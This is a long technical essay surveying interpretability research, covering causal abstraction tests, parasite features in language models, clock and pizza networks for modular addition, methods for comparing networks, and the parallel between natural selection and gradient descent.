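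Suppose a program goes through the states 1, 2, 1, 3. A stone warming in the sun is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so call its successive states s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄. If we count s₁ and s₃ as state 1, s₂ as state 2 and s₄ as state 3, the stone goes through the program's states in the right order. We could do this for any program, so we learn nothing about the stone by saying that it runs this one.

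David Chalmers replied that this definition of running a program is too weak. The stone's states match what the program did, but nothing shows that they would have matched if the program had received a different input. A program's state also usually has several components, such as the digits in a till, and Chalmers required each component to have its own counterpart in the physical system. For a stone to run machine A's program, some part of the stone would have to hold P, and changing that part would have to change the total. The swap test checks for this dependence, and an ordinary stone would fail it.

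Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) conclude in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that stronger triviality arguments could survive these extra demands if nothing limits the choice of map. Under minimal conditions, every neural network then implements every algorithm, and they think the same probably holds for the other causal accounts that philosophers have proposed.

### Fitting any network to any algorithm

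Machine B shows how this can happen. After its first step, B holds only Q and x. The inputs (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) leave it in the same state, with Q = 1 and x = 1, although x + y is 2 for one and 1 for the other. So no map can find x + y in this state. But suppose B also has a spare cell with a copy of z, which the machine never uses again. An engineer can now define P as x + Q − Copy, which equals x + y for every input, and run the swap:

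- In the base, Q = 1, x = 1 and Copy = 0, so P = 2.
- In the source, Q = 1, x = 0 and Copy = 1, so P = 0.
- She sets P to 0 and keeps x and Copy from the base. To make P equal 0, Q has to be 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.
- The machine adds x and Q and shows 0.

This is the answer machine A gives. The same trick works for every pair of inputs, so B passes the test for A's procedure even though it still adds y and z first. The swap also set Q to −1, a value it otherwise takes only when an input is negative.

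Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it if the maps between them can be any reversible function of the activity in a layer. A layer is a set of units that a network computes together. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is, and that the network's units can be arranged in the order of the algorithm's steps. The result depends mostly on two other assumptions, that different inputs produce different states in every layer and that every possible output can be reached from some state of each layer.

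Roughly, the first assumption lets the map identify the input from the state, so the map can supply whatever value the algorithm's variable would have. The second means that some state always gives the output the algorithm requires after a swap, so the map can convert the swapped values into that state. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, whatever the network computes. The assumptions are fairly realistic for language models. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer, the usual design for such models, almost certainly meets the first assumption before training, if one ignores rounding.

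A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so they also ran experiments. In one, a small network received two pairs of objects and had to determine whether both pairs matched or both differed, as opposed to one matching and the other not. The algorithm under test works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers. With rotations, the algorithm fitted the network's early layers well and the third layer much worse. With flexible maps, it fitted all the layers almost perfectly, so the difference that had seemed to show where the network stores its variables disappeared. Flexible maps also reached over 80 per cent accuracy on an untrained network with random parameters.

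The second experiment used Pythia, a family of language models. In a sentence like "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second, and it outputs the other name. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned to do this. Yet with the most flexible maps, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size perfectly. An untrained model has learned nothing about names or giving, so the perfect score comes from training the map.

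These maps worked on sentences kept out of the training data, but their accuracy was low when the test sentences used entirely new names. The maps had apparently learned something about particular names, whereas the algorithm is supposed to work for any name. Testing on inputs unlike the training data can therefore expose some bad maps.

### Several descriptions of one network

With its spare cell, machine B passes the test for A's procedure and for its own. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can likewise fit one neural network. The algorithm is then not *identifiable*, just as some causal effects are not.

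Two descriptions can both fit a system without conflict when one is a coarser version of the other. "Total = x + y + z" also fits machine B, because it only leaves out the intermediate sum. In the experiment with two pairs of objects, an algorithm with a variable only for whether the first pair matches is a coarser version of the one with a variable for each pair, so a network can consistently fit both. It is a problem when neither description is a coarser version of the other. A's procedure and B's procedure add different numbers first, so if x arrives late, A has to wait for it before doing anything, while B can add y and z in the meantime. An engineer who had accepted A's procedure as a description of B would predict the wrong delay.

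### Parasite features

The map that made B pass A's test was *linear*, meaning it only multiplied the cells' contents by fixed numbers and added the results. Many researchers restrict their maps to linear ones, or to rotations, which are linear maps that don't stretch anything. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even with these restrictions, a test can accept variables that a network doesn't use.

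Their example is the absurd hypothesis that a language model picks "is" after a man and "are" after a woman. English verbs agree with their subjects in number but not in gender, so we write "the man next to the counter is" and "the woman next to the counter is". Suppose one direction in the model's internal state controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, and we add a unit that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. The unit can't affect anything, so the model's output doesn't change.

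Suppose the new gender unit is at −2 for a man and 2 for a woman. The value on the number direction is −1 for both, since both subjects are singular, and the model writes "are" if that value goes above 0. A researcher rotates the axes so that one new axis lies halfway between the gender unit and the number direction. The two sentences differ on this axis only because of gender. But when she moves the man's sentence to the woman's position on it, both old values rise by 2. The value on the number direction goes from −1 to 1, and the model writes "are". The opposite swap moves that value from −1 to −3, further towards "is", and swapping between two men changes nothing. The absurd hypothesis predicts these effects.

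Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a variable a *parasite feature*. It joins a direction that tells the inputs apart to one that steers the output, although the model itself doesn't connect them. They prove that a linear map can always do this if both directions exist and the inputs form tight enough groups. After a swap, the state is

h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) w

where h is the list of activity values, the researcher reads the difference between the inputs along direction r, and she writes it back along direction w. With a general linear map, r and w can differ, so a small difference in gender can produce a large change in number. With a rotation they have to be the same, so the groups have to be further apart. In the example above, if the gender unit had been at −1 and 1, the swap would have brought the number direction only to 0.

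Sutter, Yao and colleagues then looked for parasite features in real language models, without adding any units. They used rotations and slightly freer maps, which also stretch two of the rotated axes. In a Pythia model with about a billion parameters, the freer maps made a subject's gender strongly affect the number of the verb, even in sentences the maps had not been trained on. Rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect. In Qwen2, the best freer map made the target verb about 17 times more likely relative to the alternative, compared with about 8 times for the best rotation. In GPT-2 the two kinds of map did about equally well, which may mean that rotations found a parasite feature there too.

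Nobody would believe that gender decides the verb, so this parasite does little harm. The other main case is more worrying because its hypothesis is plausible. The hypothesis is that Meta's language model Llama 3.1 adds two-digit numbers using a variable for the carry from units to tens, as the mechanical register does. The model gets over 99 per cent of such sums right. In 27 + 64 = 91 the units carry, and in 18 + 11 = 29 they don't, so swapping the second sum's carry into the first should give 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find this variable with rotations, but one found with the freer maps passed the swap test with high accuracy.

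Sutter, Yao and colleagues then checked whether the model uses the carry. They set the model's state to many points in the two-dimensional plane that the map had found and recorded the outputs. Sums with and without a carry were far apart along one diagonal of the plane, but the answer changed only along the other diagonal. They did the same for a variable the model does use, whether the subject is singular or plural. Singular and plural sentences each lay in the region where the model produced the matching verb.

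They also erased the plane from the model's state. Accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while erasing randomly chosen planes left it at about 99.1. Nearly half of all two-digit sums involve a carry from the units, so a model that relied on this plane for carrying should have made many more mistakes. The result isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for damage.

In the most telling check, the researchers trained maps to make the same carry signal change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9, instead of by the correct 10. Every map reached at least 96.6 per cent accuracy. Since a map can connect the carry to a change of 7 as easily as to a change of 10, success with 10 is poor evidence that the model carries in this way. The model may still have a carry variable, perhaps in a form that linear maps can't find.

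Researchers disagree about how much such cases matter. In 2024 Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion, in which a swap relies on a direction that has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that this alone doesn't make a variable spurious, because a real variable may lie partly along such a direction. Sutter, Yao and colleagues say the problem comes from joining two directions that the model handles independently. Their diagnosis is better, but they define independence only informally. For gender and number, we can judge independence from what we know of English grammar. For the carry, establishing it took several experiments, and in a less familiar task a researcher might not know which nonsense hypotheses to try.

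### What a restricted map buys

A test with a restricted map can fail, so passing it is some evidence that the system fits the description. For this reason, failing to find Llama's carry with rotations was informative, while a flexible map's perfect score on an untrained model was not. Similarly, the largest Pythia model began to get the names right after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly from the start of training, while the linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task.

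The usual justification for linear maps is the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks store variables along directions in their internal state. There is some reason to expect this, since a network's layers typically begin by taking weighted sums of what earlier layers produced, so a later layer can read a variable stored this way in one step. But networks also contain non-linear steps, and researchers have found concepts that networks seem to store in other ways. A test that allows only linear maps would miss these, and it can't establish the linear hypothesis on its own because it assumes the hypothesis is true.

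One could allow more complex maps and penalize them for their complexity, but researchers haven't agreed on how large the penalty should be. They had the same argument about *probes*, small programs trained to predict a variable from a network's internal state, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues note that they never settled it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis because the linear map's accuracy tracks the model's learning, but they admit that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so the map may have learned part of the task.

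New test inputs are a useful safeguard, but they don't always expose parasite features. In one of the 2026 experiments, a map used a review's topic, food or entertainment, to steer Llama's judgement of whether the review was positive or negative. The map still worked when all the nouns and adjectives were new. Researchers therefore also need controls like those described above, such as untrained networks and hypotheses that nobody believes, and evidence that later parts of the system use what the map picks out. This evidence is easy to get for a mechanical register, because the next wheel visibly responds.

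Whether an adding machine passes a test for A's procedure can depend on the restriction chosen. If an engineer may swap only whole cells, she will correctly reject machine B, with or without its spare cell, but she will also wrongly reject the version of A whose cells mix P and z. If she may use any linear map, she will accept the mixed version of A, but also wrongly accept B with its spare cell. If she may use only rotations, she will get both cases right, because one rotation recovers P from the mixed cells and no rotation makes B pass for every pair of inputs.

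That success is partly luck. If B's spare cell held ten times z instead of z, a suitable rotation would make B show 0.01 in the swap from the table, almost the 0 that A's procedure predicts. Whether B seemed to follow A's procedure would then depend on the size of a number that B never uses. Erasing the spare cell would reveal the mistake, because B's totals would all still be correct.

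## Comparing two neural networks that do the same task

Researchers have disagreed about whether neural networks trained on simple sums use one procedure or several, largely because they described the networks at different levels of detail. They disagreed even though two networks that do the same task should be the easiest systems to compare, since researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain.

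### Two ways to add on a clock face

In *modular addition*, numbers start again from 0 when they reach a fixed limit, the modulus. Clocks add hours with a modulus of 12, so a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add with a modulus of 59 and found that they didn't all use the same procedure. The two main procedures both begin by placing the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face.

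The *clock* procedure, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found in similar networks, adds angles. With a modulus of 12, each number is 30° further round than the one before, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same position as 30°, where 1 is. A network stores a position as the cosine and sine of its angle, so to add angles it must use the rule cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and a similar rule for the sine. For 10 and 3 the rule gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, the cosine of 30°. The clock procedure therefore requires the network to multiply its inputs.

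The *pizza* procedure finds the midpoint between the two numbers, inside the circle. The midpoints between 10 and 3, 0 and 1, and 11 and 2 all lie towards half past twelve, while the midpoint between 6 and 7 lies in the opposite direction, towards half past six. All pairs that add up to 1 have their midpoints on this line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The network only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to, and so which slice of the pizza it is in. It can do this with absolute values instead of multiplication.

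The weakness of the pizza procedure is that all the lines meet at the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. A network scores every possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score. In the clock procedure, the score of answer c for the sum a + b is cos(30° × (a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer. The pizza procedure multiplies this score by |cos(15° × (a − b))|, the distance of the midpoint from the centre.

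| Sum | Score of the right answer, clock | Score of the right answer, pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 = 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some nearly are. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so two numbers that are almost opposite on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of a pizza network's circles, it got 32.8 per cent of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent, while a clock network with three circles got all of them right.

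Several measurements distinguished the two networks. In the pizza network, as in the table, the correct answer's score depended mainly on the difference between the two numbers, but in the clock network it didn't. The pizza procedure first averages its inputs, so a small change to the first number should affect the output in the same way as a small change to the second. The similarity between these two effects was 99 per cent in the pizza network and 33 per cent in the clock network. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles, the pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variation in the pizza network's scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula.

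The procedure a network learned depended on its design. The clock network was an ordinary transformer, whose attention step sets how much weight to give each input and can therefore multiply one input by another. The pizza network had the same structure, but its attention weights were held constant. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, the networks switched abruptly from one procedure to the other. Some networks used neither and arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

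### One algorithm behind both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clock and pizza networks follow the same algorithm at a more abstract level. They call this algorithm the *approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem*, after an old result about remainders.

The exact theorem works for a modulus such as 12, which is 3 × 4. The sum of 10 and 3 modulo 12 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so it is 1, 4, 7 or 10. It also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so it is 1, 5 or 9. Only 1 is on both lists, so the answer is 1.

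The number 59 is prime, so it has no factors to use in this way. But a network can do something similar with units whose response rises and falls like a wave as the input number increases. Suppose the modulus is 66 and a unit's wave has 11 peaks. The peaks fall exactly on 0, 6, 12 and so on, so the unit responds equally to all numbers with the same remainder when divided by 6. If the modulus is 67, which is prime, the peaks fall slightly off these numbers. The response is 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6, 0.98 at 12 and 0.96 at 18, so the unit still groups numbers roughly by their remainder. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an *approximate coset*. Waves with different numbers of peaks give different groups, and the network outputs the answer that best fits all of them.

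McCracken and colleagues prove that a network needs few such waves. If a network with a modulus of 59 uses four waves chosen at random, each adding at most 1 to an answer's score, the right answer has at least a 50% chance of outscoring every other answer by more than 0.4. With a modulus of 5,900, eight waves are enough for a 50% chance that it leads by more than 0.8. When they trained networks with many different moduli, the number of waves grew with the logarithm of the modulus in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without any attention.

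In the first layer of all three kinds of network, most units responded in a single wave, and the waves looked the same once the numbers were relabelled so that each wave had one peak. Replacing units with fitted waves left the accuracy of most networks unchanged. With a modulus of 66, the networks tended to use waves whose peaks fall exactly on a remainder, as one would expect if they were doing something like the exact theorem.

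This is consistent with what Zhong and colleagues measured. McCracken and colleagues accept that clock and pizza networks compute their waves by very different circuits. They compare this to two programs that search a network of roads in the same order but store the list of places to visit in different ways. The differences reappear in the later layers of deeper transformers, where many units respond to a wave in a + b that can't be built by adding a wave in a to a wave in b. In networks without attention, such sums are enough.

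So the evidence supports both verdicts, because "find the answer that fits several waves" is a coarser description of both procedures, just as "Total = x + y + z" was for both adding machines. If an engineer finds that one kind of network handles a much larger modulus with only a few more waves, she can expect the same of the other kind. But if she finds that a pizza network makes most of its mistakes on numbers that are nearly opposite each other, she can't expect this of a clock network.

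The claim that units pick out approximate cosets rules out very little, because an approximate coset can be of any size and almost any unit with a wave-like response will pick one out. The claim that networks use a small number of waves rules out much more. A network that memorised all 3,481 sums for a modulus of 59 would not need waves, and some networks use far more than a few. Those with one hidden layer that receive the numbers in raw form, without first learning where to place them, use every possible wave, which is 29 for a modulus of 59. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a layer or a learned placement cuts this to a few, but they don't know why.

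### Comparing networks without interpreting them

Working out how small networks add took several research groups, and doing the same for every pair of larger networks would be impractical. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to tell whether two networks follow the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm. They define an *interpretation* as a high-level causal model that fits a network. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

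Nobody can list all the networks that fit an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva's procedure, *Congruity*, samples them:

1. For each network, find the parts that make no difference to how it does the task, and change them to produce variants. A variant should follow the same algorithm as the original.
2. Give all the networks the same inputs and record their internal activity.
3. Check whether network 1 is closer to its own variant or to network 2. Two networks are close if a linear map can convert the activity of each into that of the other with little error.
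4. Do the same for network 2, and repeat many times.

If the networks follow the same algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|, where n is the number of rounds and s is the number of times network 1 was closer to its own variant plus the number of times network 2 was closer to its own. If network 1 is closer to its own variant in 60 of 100 rounds and network 2 in 70, s/n is 1.3 and the score is 0.7. If both are always closer to their own variants, the score is 0.

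Sun and Toneva tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways, and the other two look for repeated numbers by comparing or counting. They then made 100 networks for each solution, with between two and six layers, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Networks that shared a solution got high scores. The average score among the four sorting solutions was 0.43, and between the sorting and counting solutions it was 0.01.

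Sun and Toneva also compared language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on naming the receiver in sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. Earlier researchers had traced the parts involved and found that models work alike on this task within each family but differently across families. The congruity scores matched this finding, averaging 0.92 within one family, 0.73 within the other and 0.13 between them. This is encouraging because the models ranged from about 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. But the two families also had different training data and somewhat different designs, which could lower the score between them even on a task they do in the same way. Sun and Toneva also could not explain why two of the smaller Pythia models scored as high as they did against GPT-2 models.

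### Why the level has to be chosen

Sun and Toneva prove that it is useless to define two networks as following the same algorithm whenever they match at some level of description, because this makes any two networks with the same outputs equivalent. Any network can be described by its input and output alone, and at that level any two networks that give the same answers match. Restricting the definition to detailed descriptions doesn't help. If we put adding machines A and B in one case, ran them side by side and showed the average of their totals, A's procedure and B's procedure would both fit the new machine.

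So Congruity has to compare networks at a particular level, and Sun and Toneva say that this level depends entirely on how the researcher makes the variants. In the permutation test, each sorting network's variants kept both the sorting and that network's own check after it. If the variants could have used any of the four checks, a sorting network would have been no closer to its own variants than to the others, and the score among the four sorting networks should have been close to 1 instead of 0.43.

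Either choice could be right, depending on the finding. One of the sorting solutions checks whether the sorted list alternates between odd and even numbers, and another checks whether the gaps between neighbours are all equal. Suppose a fault swaps the 4 and the 6 after sorting, giving 1, 2, 3, 6, 5, 4, 7, 8, 9, 10. The first solution accepts the list because odd and even numbers still alternate, but the second rejects it. An engineer can therefore carry over the finding that a network depends on sorting, but not a finding about how it responds to this fault. She can't tell from a score of 0.43 which findings carry over.

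The scores are also hard to compare across experiments. Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech. Their baseline, the average score over all words, was 0.48, which is higher than the score among four solutions that all begin by sorting. Sun and Toneva treat only scores well above this baseline, such as those for full stops and closing brackets, as signs of a shared process.

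The formula can even give the highest score to networks that are easy to tell apart. Suppose the variants of network 1 are always 1 unit from each other, those of network 2 are always 7 units from each other, and the distance between the two groups is always 5. Network 1 is then always closer to its own variants than to the other group, while network 2 is always closer to the other group, so s/n is 1 and the score is also 1. Reporting the two halves of s separately would reveal the problem.

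The example isn't far-fetched, because coarse descriptions tend to have scattered variants. Sun and Toneva call the greatest distance between two implementations of an interpretation its *compression*, κ. Leaving out some error terms, they prove that

distance between interpretations ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + distance between the networks' activity

Similar activity is therefore strong evidence of a shared interpretation only if both interpretations are detailed enough for κ₁ and κ₂ to be small. For a very coarse interpretation, the limit is so high that it gives almost no information.

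A graded score therefore mostly leaves open which level of description to use. But it makes the question easier to discuss, because the list of permitted changes shows exactly which differences the researcher has decided to ignore.

### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins suggested in 2024 that two networks that succeed at the same task are more likely to be alike if the task is difficult. According to their *contravariance principle*, the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can do it. They offered the principle partly to explain why networks trained to recognise objects develop internal activity resembling that in the visual areas of the brain.

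The restriction to a given size is essential, because a large enough network can compute the same outputs by a longer method, and no condition on the outputs can rule it out. A harder task does rule out more networks, as a fifth condition on Marr's till ruled out the till that took cube roots.

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn the informal principle into theorems about *minimal* networks, which have no redundant units. One theorem concerns the choice of variables within a layer. Suppose network A has units for x and y, while network B has units for x + y and x − y. Either pair can be calculated from the other. But in many networks the units also replace negative values with 0, and this makes the two pairs behave differently. If x stays at 2 while y goes from −1 to 0 to 1, A's second unit gives 0, 0, 1, while B's units give 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1. Each of B's outputs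 changes by a constant amount at each step, so no weighted sum of them can give 0, 0, 1.

Two networks whose activity matches under a linear map both before and after this step must have units that match one to one, apart from their order and scale. This holds only for units that the networks use for the task. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of units a layer needs to do it. If a layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 80, at least 80 of them will match. A second theorem shows that in minimal networks, a match in the final layer implies a match in the earlier ones, with rare exceptions.

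Yamins and Nayebi go too far when they conclude that for hard tasks it matters little how researchers compare networks, and even that the search for the right measure is "a bit moot". Some popular measures can still rate two matching networks as different because one has duplicate units, unless researchers correct for this. The main channel that carries information between layers in a transformer is also an exception, since its individual units need not match. Most importantly, Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that nobody has established whether real networks or brains are close to minimal, or whether training tends to produce the exceptional cases.

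The clock and pizza networks don't refute the theorems, because modular addition is easy and the networks that learn it often have many more units than they need. The principle leads us to expect the most variety on easy tasks, so modular addition is a poor guide to how much large networks resemble one another. Yamins and Nayebi therefore advise neuroscientists to study animals on complex, natural tasks instead of simplified ones.

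The evidence from more demanding tasks is mixed. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 study in which Ann Huang and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, from different random starting points. Networks trained on harder tasks were more alike in how their activity changed over time but less alike in their parameters. This is consistent with the theory, because different parameters can compute the same function. For example, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out often leaves the network's output unchanged.

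Other networks solve the same task in quite different ways. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes recurrent networks that learned the same input-output relationship with different internal structures. The comparison of GPT-2 and Pythia is also hard to reconcile with a strong version of the principle. Both families learned to predict text, which is about as hard a task as researchers have given a network, yet they pick out the right name in different ways. A defender of the principle could reply that neither family predicts text nearly as well as possible and that neither is minimal.

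The principle also has a gap, because having fewer solutions doesn't guarantee that they are more alike. An easy task might have a thousand nearly identical solutions, and a hard one only two that have little in common, such as sorting and counting. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) makes this objection in a discussion of how the brain controls movement, and proposes removing parameters from a model of movement to see which behaviours disappear first. These should be the behaviours with the least varied solutions if demanding behaviours have few and similar solutions, or the behaviours with the most varied solutions if demanding behaviours draw on the whole system in many different ways.

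## Whether natural selection and gradient descent are the same process

Some biologists and computer scientists claim that natural selection and gradient descent share more than a coarse description. They have found that equations for the two processes match under certain assumptions. People who use human evolution to draw conclusions about the goals of AI systems often rely on this match, so it matters what the assumptions are and which findings hold without them.

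### From the Price equation to Lande's equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Suppose a population contains several types. Type i makes up a share qᵢ of the population and has the trait value zᵢ. Its relative fitness wᵢ is the number of offspring each member leaves, divided by the population's average, so its share in the next generation is qᵢwᵢ. Its offspring may differ from their parents by an average of Δzᵢ. The mean trait z̄ therefore changes by

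Δz̄ = Σ qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σ qᵢzᵢ = Σ qᵢ(wᵢ − 1)zᵢ + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

The sum with (wᵢ − 1) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive if members with larger values leave more offspring. The other sum averages the differences between parents and offspring, counting parents with many offspring more heavily. Writing E for an average gives the Price equation in its usual form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

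In the earlier example, a tenth of the population carries a variant and averages 1.1 offspring, while everyone else averages one. Let z be 1 for carriers and 0 for the rest. The average number of offspring is 1.01, so the carriers' relative fitness is 1.1/1.01, or about 1.089. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.089, or about 0.009, which raises the carriers' share from 10 to 10.9 per cent, as before. The other term is zero because offspring have the same z as their parent.

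The Price equation only rearranges the definition of an average, so it can't be wrong and it applies to almost anything. *Dynamical BLUP modeling of reaction norm evolution*, a paper on how flexible traits evolve, notes that z, the quantity being averaged, can be any property with a numerical value and need not be biological.

In the 1970s, the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande published a more informative equation, which follows from the Price equation with three further assumptions. These are easiest to see for a single trait, such as the length of a bird's beak.

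1. *Offspring inherit part of the trait.* A bird's beak length is the sum of an inherited part and a part due to its circumstances, such as its diet as a chick. On average, offspring receive the inherited part unchanged. If we apply the Price equation to the inherited part, the second term disappears and Δz̄ = Cov(w, inherited part).
2. *The inherited part affects fitness only through the trait.* Let β be the slope of relative fitness against beak length, or how much relative fitness rises per extra millimetre. Let G be the variance of the inherited part. Then Cov(w, inherited part) = Gβ.
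3. *The trait follows a normal distribution*, the familiar bell curve, with variance P. If the whole curve shifts slightly to the right, the number of birds with beak length z changes in proportion to (z − z̄)/P. Mean fitness W̄ therefore rises at the rate Cov(W, z)/P. Dividing by W̄ turns this into the slope of ln W̄, the logarithm of mean fitness, and it equals Cov(w, z)/P, which is β.

The result is Lande's equation:

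Δz̄ = G ∇ln W̄

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of slopes with one for each trait. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, a review of models of fast evolution, describes the equation as the key theoretical tool for studying how traits evolve. The equation has the same form as a step of gradient descent, with G in place of the step size and the logarithm of mean fitness in place of the error. Selection moves uphill and gradient descent moves downhill, which changes only the sign.

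Biologists can't take the third assumption for granted. The closely related *breeder's equation* multiplies the selected parents' advantage by the heritable fraction of the variance. If the selected birds' beaks are 2 mm longer than average and half the variance is heritable, their offspring's beaks will be 1 mm longer than average. In *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, Houchmandzadeh (2013) points out that this equation relies strongly on the parents' inherited parts being normally distributed, although nobody can observe those parts directly. He derived an exact alternative that works for any distribution of inherited parts, but it requires the fitness function to have the shape of a bell curve.

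### Two correlated traits

With several traits, G becomes a table of inherited variances and covariances. Suppose that the G of a population of birds, in square millimetres, is:

| | Beak length | Beak depth |
|---|---|---|
| Beak length | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Beak depth | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The covariance of 0.2 means that genes for longer beaks also tend to make beaks deeper. Suppose that longer beaks raise fitness and depth has no effect on it, so the gradient is (1, 0). (Real selection is seldom this strong.) Length increases by 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4 mm, and depth by 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.2 mm. Plain gradient ascent with a step size of 0.4 would increase length by 0.4 mm and leave depth unchanged.

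Biologists call the change in depth an *indirect* response to selection. In *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, a study of the plant *Brassica rapa*, a trait's direct response is its own variance times its own slope, and its indirect response is its covariance with each other trait times that trait's slope, summed over the other traits.

An indirect response can even outweigh a direct one. If deeper beaks are slightly harmful, so that the gradient is (1, −0.4), depth changes by 0.2 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.04 mm. Beaks get deeper although selection favours shallower ones, whereas plain gradient ascent would make them 0.16 mm shallower. Mean fitness still rises, because length increases by 0.32 mm and the gain from that exceeds the loss from depth. Variances and covariances can change the direction of a step, but they can't make a small step lower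 mean fitness. They can prevent change, however. If the birds had no inherited differences in length, selection could not lengthen their beaks.

A researcher could remove the difference between the two rules by rescaling and combining length and depth into new traits with equal variances and no covariance. Lande's equation would then become plain gradient ascent. But the change that plain gradient ascent produces depends on the choice of variables, while the change that selection produces doesn't. If beak length is measured in centimetres, for example, the slope of 1 per millimetre becomes 10 per centimetre, and gradient ascent with the same step size of 0.4 would lengthen the beak by 4 cm instead of 0.4 mm. In Lande's equation the variance also changes with the units, to 0.004 square centimetres, so the beak still grows by 0.04 cm, or 0.4 mm.

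In *Conjugate Natural Selection*, Raab, de Alfaro and Liu (2022) raise this problem of units against plain gradient descent. They illustrate it with the journey from Rome to Chicago. The cities have nearly the same latitude, so on a flat grid of latitude and longitude the quickest way to approach Chicago seems to be due west, but on the globe it is north-west. *Natural gradient descent* measures a step by how much it changes a set of probabilities instead of by how far the parameters move. They prove that it gives the best available approximation to the replicator equation, a standard model of selection. In that model, each type's share grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average.

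This result brings selection close to natural gradient descent, which engineers seldom use in its exact form because it needs a table with a row and a column for every parameter. For a network with a million parameters, that table has a trillion entries. The replicator equation is also an incomplete model of evolution. As Raab and colleagues note, it can't produce new types, because a type whose share of the population is zero stays at zero.

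### Frank's law

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank thinks the resemblance extends to most learning methods. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, proposes the formula

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is the list of parameters or average traits. The *force* f is the slope of performance with respect to each one. The *metric* M stretches or shrinks the step by different amounts in different directions. The *bias* b covers changes that don't come from the current slope, and the *noise* ξ covers random changes that average to zero.

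For natural selection, Mf is the covariance term of the Price equation, where M is the table of trait variances and f is the slopes of fitness. The bias is the equation's other term, the average difference between offspring and parents. To cover methods that keep only one list of parameters, Frank lets the population shrink toward its mean. The slope of a line fitted through the population then approaches the gradient at a single point, and M no longer has to be a variance.

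Different methods fill in the terms differently:

| Process | Metric M | Bias b | Noise ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Variances and covariances of the traits | Differences between parents and offspring | Chance changes in the population |
| Plain gradient descent | The same step size for every parameter | None | None |
| Stochastic gradient descent | The same step size for every parameter | None | Error from estimating slopes on a small batch of examples |
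| Gradient descent with momentum | The same step size for every parameter | Continued movement in the direction of earlier steps | As above, if it uses small batches |
| Newton's method | Inverse of the curvature | None | None |

Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. For the error (*w* − 3)², the slope at *w* = 5 is 4 and the curvature is 2, so the method moves *w* down by 4/2 and reaches the minimum at 3 in one step. Frank compares this with selection because a population also moves less in directions where it has little variance. But an engineer calculates the curvature to take a better step, whereas a population's variances depend on its history, and it may well have little variation in the direction that would help it most.

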